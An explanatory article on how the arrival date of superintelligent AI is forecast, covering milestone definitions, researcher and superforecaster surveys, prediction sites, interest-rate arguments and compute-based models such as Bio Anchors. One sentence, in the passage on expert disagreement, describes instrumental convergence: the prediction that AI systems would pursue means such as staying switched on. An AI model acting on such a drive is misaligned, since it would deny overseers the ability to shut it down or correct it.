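# When superintelligent AI might arrive: how the date is estimated, and how attention to the problem affects it

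## What is being forecast, and what does attention have to do with it?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that would be "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). A superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a mass of cultured brain tissue, and it would not have to be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify because they are not single intellects, and although they can do things that no individual can, they are worse than one person at many things, such as holding a conversation.

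Forecasters estimate when superintelligent AI might arrive by surveying experts, extending trends in computing power or measured AI ability, modeling how research proceeds, and looking at how long other hard problems took to solve. The date depends on the technology, but also on how many researchers work on the problem, how much money they have, whether they think they can solve it, and whether anyone fears the result enough to stop them. Field attention is a short name for the people, money, belief and concern that scientists and society direct at a problem. Some forecasters state their assumptions about it, while others leave them implicit.

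### The targets

Many published dates refer to something other than superintelligence, usually something easier to measure or likely to come sooner.

The narrowest of these targets is the superhuman AI researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called AI 2027. The system only has to excel at AI research, which requires writing the code for experiments and what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In principle, it could still be mediocre at other work, such as law. Forecasters care about this target because reaching it could speed up all later AI development.

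Top-expert-dominating AI must match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not just those of one trade. One test in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. For superintelligence, the group uses the same jobs but requires the system to exceed the best human by twice the margin by which the best human exceeds the median professional. If, for illustration, the median professional scores 0 and the best scores 4, top-expert-dominating AI must score 4 and superintelligence 12. This puts a number on Bostrom's "much smarter", though the group could as easily have picked a factor of three as two.

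Academic surveys use different terms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. It asked many of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about the full automation of labour, which requires that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

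On mental ability alone, a superhuman AI researcher is the least demanding milestone, followed by top-expert-dominating AI and then superintelligence. HLMI and the full automation of labour have no clear place in this order. They require a machine to compete with ordinary workers rather than the top expert in each field, but it must also be cheap and able to do "every task", including physical ones such as wiring a new house. Superintelligence could therefore exist while electricians still had plenty of work.

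Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its level of capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 used it for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often take this to mean that the economy grows ten times faster. Systems well short of superintelligence might cause that if enough people used them, while a superintelligence that was never used outside a laboratory might not.

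The meanings of the labels also vary. In an older survey, HLMI meant machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower standard than doing every task. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues attach the older wording to Grace and colleagues' results. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is even less precise, though it usually means something around the human level. The AI Futures Project has largely given up the term in favour of more exact milestones, and anyone comparing two AGI dates has to check what each forecaster meant.

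### Existing, spreading, transforming

Forecasters who agree on a definition can still choose different moments to forecast, and Sarma and colleagues separate three. A capability exists when the first system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people build that capability into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when the effects become measurable at scale in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

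Computer scientists tend to forecast the first of these, and economists the last. In an example from the RAND review, one person predicts AGI by 2030 and another predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both forecasts could be right, and the two people could agree about every technical fact.

The length of time between the stages is disputed. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to follow. By contrast, companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But these examples concern different gaps. ChatGPT's growth is evidence that the step from capability to deployment has become short. The factories are evidence about the next step, in which firms reorganise their work around the new tool, and user numbers are weak evidence of how long that takes.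 Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help to plan and carry out its own deployment, which electricity could not do. However, a company might also hold a system back for legal or strategic reasons.

Grace and colleagues tried to keep their respondents to the first stage with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but it may not have worked. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so HLMI and the full automation of labour should arrive at about the same time, yet the median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. One of several explanations the researchers offer is that respondents asked about occupations pictured employers actually replacing their staff.

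The stage that matters depends on the decision. Someone worried about AI-designed weapons needs to know when the capability will exist, since a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely used. A ministry planning for unemployment can watch the labour market and will probably have more time to react.

### Reading a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates. For each year, it gives the chance that the target has arrived by then. The median is the date at which that chance reaches 50%, and an 80% interval runs from the date at which it reaches 10% to the date at which it reaches 90%. The mode is the most likely year of arrival.

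Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses as an example the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project then held for when top-expert-dominating AI would arrive. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo put the chance of arrival by then at only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The distribution gave a 28% chance of arrival before the US presidential term ends in January 2029, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one following, and 24% after that.

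Anyone who hears only "2030" will probably picture something like 2029 to 2031. That range leaves out a better than one in four chance of arrival before 2029, which would leave little time to prepare, and a roughly equal chance that arrival is still to come in 2037. The long right-hand tail is typical, because nothing can arrive earlier than today, whereas an unforeseen obstacle could delay arrival by decades.

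The tail also makes medians slide. Suppose that January 2029 had come without the target being met, and that Kokotajlo had learned nothing else in the meantime. The first 28 percentage points would be gone. Of the 72 left, 35 fall in the next presidential term, which is just under half, so the median would now lie a little beyond January 2033. It would have moved at least two years later without any change of mind about the technology. (In fact Kokotajlo's view moved the other way. In November 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues gave this target a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.)

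Confusing the mode with the median can exaggerate how much a forecast has changed. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the forecasters complained that several newspapers had made this mistake by comparing the year the forecasters once thought most likely with a newer median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 over those months, a modest delay.

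Two people can seem to disagree even when they hold the same distribution. One stresses that the world might change completely within a few years, and the other replies that ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord accepts both statements, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. Ord also thinks that most people should hold a broad distribution, because well-informed experts disagree so much that nobody has good grounds for assuming the others are wrong. This is persuasive as advice on how confident to be, but less helpful for deciding where the distribution should be centred.

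### Compute and effective compute

Many timelines rest on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system, running it or experimenting on it. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one elementary sum on a computer. A raw count misses improvements in method. If a new training algorithm reaches last year's performance with a third of the calculation, each operation now does the work of three. Effective compute corrects for this:

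effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

The efficiency term is relative to the algorithms of some chosen starting year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from a research group that tracks AI trends, breaks training compute down further, into the money invested and the calculation each dollar buys:

effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

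If a developer triples its spending, buys chips that do 1.5 times as much per dollar, and doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, its physical compute rises 4.5 times and its effective compute nine times. Forecasters can express the distance to a target in effective compute. A 2023 framework from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy includes a best guess that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value.

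Every term in that product depends on what people do. Spending depends on what investors expect, and algorithmic efficiency on the work of researchers. Operations per dollar depend on engineers and research funding, though their growth can look like a law of nature, partly because of the name Moore's law, the long-running regularity by which computing power doubled every year or two. Bostrom noted in 1998 that a new chip took about 400 engineers and that the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on microchip research, and he warned that progress could slow once the funding levelled off.

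### Four roles of attention

The idea that recognising a problem can matter more than technical progress on it is therefore less odd than it sounds. But the idea is ambiguous, because attention can affect a forecast in four ways.

Attention affects the pace of research because it brings in people and money, which make more experiments possible. Bostrom quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who blamed AI's long stall on shrinking budgets. By his account, researchers went from using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, and this drop in spending cancelled out the falling price of computing.

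Attention also includes the belief that the goal is reachable, which comes before people and money because it affects whether anyone supplies them at all. Bostrom expected leading AI laboratories to have hardware matching the human brain within ten years of such hardware first appearing anywhere, and sooner if funding agencies came to appreciate what human-level AI could do.

Attention may be a sign of how near the goal is, if the people entering the field know something about its progress. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as such a sign, a set of informed bets by people risking their own money. Moravec's history is a reason for caution, since funding was lavish in the 1960s, when the goal was still very far off.

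Attention can also lead people to slow AI development or prepare for its effects. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, but in the same article they call for one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Bostrom had expected strong political opposition to AI beyond the human level but thought development would probably continue anyway.

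These roles have different effects, and a single event can play several of them. A billion dollars of new investment brings the date forward by paying for research. It may also show that investors think the date is close, which changes what an observer should believe without changing the date. A forecaster who has already included the billion in a model of research spending may be counting it twice if they move the estimate earlier again because investors seem confident.

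## What do researchers, forecasters and markets expect?

The most direct way to estimate when superintelligent AI will arrive is to ask people who might know. In 2026, their answers ranged from 2027 to about 2050. The answers vary partly because the questions are about different milestones, and partly because pollsters differ in how they choose people, word questions and combine answers. Bond and share prices also reflect something of investors' expectations, but inferring a date from them takes a fair amount of theory.

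### How a survey produces a date

Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in October 2023. The journal version appeared two years later, so the answers are older than its publication date suggests. The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research, and found email addresses for most of them. They offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and got responses from 15% of the working addresses. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on superintelligence would not be more likely than others to open it.

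For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them received the probabilities and estimated how many years it would be until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half received the years and estimated the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Three points don't define a full timeline, so the team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Gamma curves start at zero on the day of the survey and can have the long right-hand tail typical of timelines. The team counted an answer of "never" as 100 million years.

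The team then averaged the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. That mean reaches 50% for HLMI in 2047. Averaging people's dates can give a different result. Suppose three respondents are certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030, 2050 and 2200 respectively. The averaged curve rises to one third in 2030 and two thirds in 2050, so it crosses 50% in 2050, while the average of the three dates is 2093.

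The choice between median and mean also makes a large difference with real survey answers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that used the weaker definition of HLMI, which covers only most jobs. Respondents gave the date by which they thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving. The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081, excluding the 4% who thought the chance would never reach 50%. A few people who expect a wait of centuries can raise the mean a lot, and no one can offset their answers by giving a date in the past.

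In the HLMI question, Grace and colleagues also told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 2047 forecast therefore assumes that researchers keep working. It excludes a war or a collapse in funding, and might exclude a treaty against advanced AI, depending on how one reads "negative". This condition matters because the same respondents thought that AI would have progressed noticeably more slowly over the previous decade with half the researchers or half the money.

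The question about the full automation of labour did not include that assumption, which may partly explain its median of 2116. The order of the questions may also have mattered. Respondents first estimated dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a hard case just beforehand may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

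### What AI researchers expected in 2023, and what they want now

The median date for HLMI was 2061 in the team's 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Little more than a year later, in the 2023 survey, it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116 between the last two surveys. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues included in 2023, but researchers from those two answered much like the others in 2023, so the added venues do not explain the shift.

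Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, two open letters about AI risk were widely publicised, and governments began to discuss regulation. The respondents had therefore seen both better systems and far more excitement about them. In both years the team also asked when AI would manage 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay, and the expected dates moved earlier by an average of one year. Most of these tasks were less than ten years away to begin with, which left less room for movement, but the 13-year shift in the overall forecast still looks more like a change of outlook than a count of milestones reached. The range of things that one chatbot could do might have justified such a change, but for many respondents the general excitement might have caused it.

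The wording of the question changed the forecasts even more than the year between surveys did. People asked to give years for set probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. Those asked to give probabilities for set years put it 34 years away, in 2057. The team assigned people to the two versions at random, so the 17-year gap comes from the form of the question. Both versions gave earlier dates than the combined 2022 result, so the shift towards earlier dates is real, but the combined date of 2047 is mostly a compromise between two quite different answers.

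Superintelligence would also have to be more capable than HLMI. The survey's closest question was about AI "vastly better" than humans across all professions. The median respondent gave this a 10% chance of existing within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty. Combined with the 2047 median for HLMI, this very roughly suggests superintelligence in the 2070s. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had expected a somewhat faster transition, giving superintelligence a median 75% chance within thirty years of HLMI.

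All of these views predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to the newest survey of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose a slower rate than the current one. The questions differ, so the rise in support for slowing down may be smaller than it looks. Still, researchers who thought dangerous AI was fifty years away would have little reason to want a slowdown now.

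In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies wrote that these companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that work. A signature is not a forecast, since a person might sign because they see a 10% chance that the companies are that close. But the signatories, who include the chief scientist of OpenAI, had seen more of the unreleased systems than almost anyone who answers an academic survey.

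### Panels, tournaments and forecasting sites

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in prediction. Superforecasters have no special knowledge of AI, but they have an unusually good record in forecasting competitions, mostly on geopolitical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that their accuracy on such questions persists from year to year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs that panel, has surveyed superforecasters alongside AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers since June 2025. The panel's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, compared with 16 minutes for the larger 2023 questionnaire.

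In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster expected it in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI here meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

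Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median member of each group gave that only an 80% chance. An unconditional median is therefore later. It falls where the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their unconditional median lies about halfway between, around 2057. (This treats the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them all, which is good enough for a rough figure.)

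Another reason to expect a late date is that the institute asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. A system could meet the definition for years while the panelists argued about it, and one that a company kept secret would not count. The answers should therefore be later than forecasts of when AGI will first exist, by however long it takes experts to notice and accept it.

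In the institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, the superforecasters' median for AGI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters' median is now 13 years earlier and the experts' is four years later. The questions and the people were different, so the small change among experts means little. Better evidence comes from 264 panelists who were asked the same question twice, nine months apart, about how important AI would be by 2040. On a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

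Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months by more than AI experts had. The experts' forecasts were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* noted that, soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score that the median expert had predicted for 2030 on a hard programming benchmark, at least on one set of its problems.

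Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. Grace and colleagues report that its median date for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the date had slipped to July 2033, while a less demanding "weakly general AI" was forecast for February 2028. Some of the site's definitions include robotics tests, which would make them harder to meet than a definition limited to office work.

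The earliest dates come from small groups that follow the field full time. In November 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). In the same month, the AI Futures Project settled on 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Who answered | When | Target | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | HLMI, weaker definition | 2040 |
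| Grace and colleagues' respondents | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| The same survey, repeated | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| The same survey, repeated | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Tournament superforecasters; experts | 2022 | AGI | 2060; 2046 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel: superforecasters; experts | April–May 2026 | AGI that most panelists recognise, if before 2100 | 2047; 2050 |
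| Metaculus users | February 2026 | General AI | 2033 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

Different definitions cannot account for all of the disagreement in the 2026 rows. Top-expert-dominating AI requires more ability than the panel's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Yet the panel's median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20% once the chance that it doesn't is included. The panel's requirements about price, public release and agreement might explain a delay of several years, but not one of decades. The six months between the forecasts cannot explain the gap either, unless the typical expert has changed their mind sharply since May.

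Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They think this consistency across independent methods strengthens the evidence, but the methods are not all that independent. Metaculus users can read the surveys, panelists can read the AI Futures Project, and everybody saw the same products come out. A single impressive AI model or persuasive essay can move all the forecasts at once. Their agreement on direction is still some evidence, but weaker than the number of separate forecasts would suggest.

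### Reading a date from interest rates

Bond traders do not have to name a date for superintelligence, but the price of a 30-year bond depends on what they think the next thirty years will be like. Most versions of the argument use the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so expected growth pushes the rate up. In its simplest form the relationship is:

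real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

*AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, uses long-term interest rates to infer whether investors expect transformative AI soon. The title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. The paper argues that expecting transformative AI should raise long-term rates whether people think it will go very well or very badly. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them later. People who expect a higher risk of extinction also have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend the money. Less saving pushes rates up. Rates were low, so the paper concludes that markets did not expect such AI within about thirty years.

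How much low interest rates rule out depends on how likely investors think faster growth is. Suppose that impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, so that a 30-year bond yields 3%. If investors became certain that growth would jump to 20% after 15 years, the yield would rise to 12%. If they gave that future a 50% chance, the yield would be about 5.1%, and at a 10% chance it would be only about 3.3%. The effect is weak because a bond is worth most to its owner in the futures where they did not get rich, so those futures have the most influence on its price. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of transformative AI, but rates would be almost as low if investors gave it a 10% chance as if they dismissed it.

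An effect of a third of a percentage point is also hard to distinguish from the effects of other things that move long-term rates, such as central banks, government debt and ageing populations. AI might even lower rates, because workers who expect to lose their wages have a reason to save more, and so does anyone who thinks that owning capital will matter more once labour is cheap. The efficient-market hypothesis also depends on investors correcting wrong prices. An investor who expects transformative AI in ten years could bet on higher rates, but they might have to hold a losing position for most of that time, and they could not collect their winnings if AI caused human extinction.

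Rising interest rates would be just as hard to interpret. Companies borrow heavily to build data centres, and that can raise rates even if lenders expect AI only to improve office software.

Share prices are an ambiguous guide to what investors expect from AI. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so investors who expect a great deal from AI should pay more for AI companies. But the price combines the chance that AI transforms the economy, the profits if it does, and the part of those profits that the company and its shareholders keep. If a chipmaker's shares double, investors may think that transformative AI has become twice as likely, or only that the company's competitors have fallen behind. Expected growth also raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. In the simple model with θ equal to 1, the larger profits and the heavier discount cancel out exactly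 for the market as a whole, so its price would not depend on how much growth investors expected.

Prices also respond to events that have little to do with capability. Technology shares had their worst day in a year on 5 November 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast earlier. Investors and forecasters could both have been right, since a company can lose money on a technology that arrives early. But if funding for data centres ran out, the forecasters would have to reconsider their dates.

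### Wording, refusals and self-selection

The 17-year gap between the two versions of the HLMI question is small compared with some other effects of how a question is asked. In a test that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5% when they replied with a percentage. When they saw the odds of some other rare events and replied in the form "1 in X", the median was 750,000 times lower, or roughly one in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites this test to criticize how the institute worded and presented a later question on AI progress. The way a question is asked probably affects dates less than tiny probabilities, since most people have a better feel for twenty years than for one in a million. But both results suggest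 that many respondents have no settled estimate and form one from cues in the question. Only 7.6% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said they had previously thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive.

A survey question can also make people think of a subject. Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction and similar disasters, and got median probabilities of 5% or 10%. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when AI researchers wrote about their concerns in their own words, only 3% gave existential risk as their greatest worry. A person can believe in a 5% risk and worry more about something else, so we can infer little from a survey's median about how much attention researchers usually pay to the risk.

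Only 15% of the invited researchers replied, so Grace and colleagues checked whether they differed from the other 85% by comparing public information about random samples of both groups. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than average to take part. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the predicted date, but region did. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. People in Asia were slightly less likely to reply, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

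Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics also declined, the published dates are too early. A comparison of citations and job titles would not reveal this, because public profiles do not show what people think of the survey.

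Self-selection begins before anyone is invited to a survey, because people choose their field partly by what they think is possible. Müller and Bostrom's survey allows a comparison, because they approached four separate groups. People at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), who had committed themselves to the idea that the field should aim for it, gave a median date of 2040. The median was 2050 for both the hundred most-cited authors in AI and members of a Greek professional association, and 2048 for people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, many of whom were critical of claims about easy progress. In the AGI group 65% replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and the overall median was also 2040.

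A ten-year bias is noticeable, but it is smaller than the effect of asking for a probability instead of a year. The groups differed much more about how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI. The AGI group gave a median chance of 90% that it would arrive within thirty years, and the most-cited authors gave 50%. Self-selection may therefore matter more for forecasts of superintelligence than for forecasts of the human-level targets that most surveys ask about.

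The same pattern would appear if the enthusiasts knew more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who were least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of the sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may seek them out. Grace and colleagues saw a similar association between thinking about the issue and being concerned about it, and said that they could not tell which came first. Both findings are about danger, and applying them to dates requires a further inference.

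A record of predictions is a fairer test of knowledge, and so far it does not favour either side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. This counts equally against the ideas that enthusiasm had made the first group careless and that they had special insight. But a single year of test scores is weak evidence about whether progress will speed up once AI does more of the research, and much of the case for 2027 depends on that speed-up.

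People who had no part in building the technology have also come to expect early dates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. They may have good sources, but most presumably rely on what the companies and forecasters tell them. If so, their agreement adds little evidence that the early dates are correct.

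## How is a date derived from computing power?

To derive a date from computing power, a forecaster estimates how much calculation a human-level mind requires and projects how much will be available in each future year. The forecast date is the first year in which supply meets the requirement. Supply depends partly on chips and partly on how much anyone will pay to use them for AI. Readers can examine these assumptions separately to see which one produces the date.

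### Bostrom's calculation

Early estimates based the computing power required on the human brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because computer-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up by size gives 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second for the whole brain.

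Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain, and Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The check is loose, since a tenth or a hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

Bostrom used 10^14 as a low estimate and got a high one by counting synapses, the connections between nerve cells:

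10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 and thought the true figure could not be much higher. It might be far lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and so repeat the same signal.

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer managed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, and processor speeds were doubling every 12 to 18 months. The low estimate is about 67 times as much, or six doublings. That takes six years at the faster pace and nine at the slower, and Bostrom gave a range of 2004 to 2008. The high estimate is about 167,000 times as much, or a little over 17 doublings, which gives 2015 or 2024. (Those are Bostrom's published dates, and they fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17. The rounded figure would give about 2014 and 2022.)

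But these dates are for the best supercomputer in the world, which AI researchers did not have. Bostrom therefore allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get such machines, and less if funders came to appreciate the prospect. At a 12-month doubling time, computers become about a thousand times faster in ten years. The high estimate of the brain's power is also about a thousand times the low one, so funding could move the date as far as uncertainty about how brains work.

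Moravec's own date shows the same thing. Starting from the same 10^14, Moravec expected suitable machines in the 2020s, because they would make economic sense only once a "brain" cost about $1,000. Moravec saw no point in occupying a scarce $20 million machine with the imitation of a single person while real people were plentiful and cheap. Bostrom thought even massive extra funding would buy only a modest increase in computing power in the short term, because a machine only twice as fast as the record holder cost $94 million. Neither Moravec nor Bostrom allowed for companies that would spend billions of dollars on computers for AI.

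### From running a mind to training one

Bostrom and Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a mind, but developers of modern AI also have to train it. Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the network performs well, and it takes far more computation than producing a single answer. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model of when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI system. *Draft report on AI timelines* warned that the numbers were still changing, but the model, usually called Bio Anchors, became the best-known forecast of its kind.

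Nobody knows what counts as "training" a human brain, so Cotra used six comparisons, or anchors. The table gives each anchor's median compute and weight, as summarised by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's calculation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from stretches of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
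| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network that learns from stretches of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network that learns from stretches of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the calculation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

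The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. When a network is trained to guess the next word of a sentence, each guess can be checked at once, but when it is trained to run a business, it might take months to see whether a decision paid off, and each lesson then takes far more calculation. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the model. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

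On the supply side, Cotra projected the three terms of effective compute. In this projection, the price of calculation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. Cotra based the ceiling on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. It rests on the political assumption that a country might one day take AI about as seriously as the United States took building the atomic bomb.

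Combining the two sides gives an 8% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision. Cotra also thought the model was too optimistic about the next few years, when regulation or other obstacles might slow progress, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when researchers would probably have found other ways to build transformative AI.

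### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, left brains out and started from the errors that language models make. Their method, the Direct Approach, relies on a scaling law, a formula for how those errors shrink as a model grows:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and researchers find A, B, α and β by experiment. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is not fully predictable.

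The removable part of the loss measures how easily a perfect judge could distinguish the model's writing from a person's. If it is 0.01, each token shifts the judge's odds by about 1% on average, so a judge who starts at even odds needs about 460 tokens to become 99% sure. Epoch AI guesses that human judges need about 53 times as much text, so an expert would have to read some 24,000 tokens, or about four scientific papers, to reliably identify the model's writing. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model that can pass as human over that length is at least as competent as the people it imitates. With Epoch AI's central values for the constants, reducing the removable loss to 0.01 takes on the order of 10^32 FLOP.

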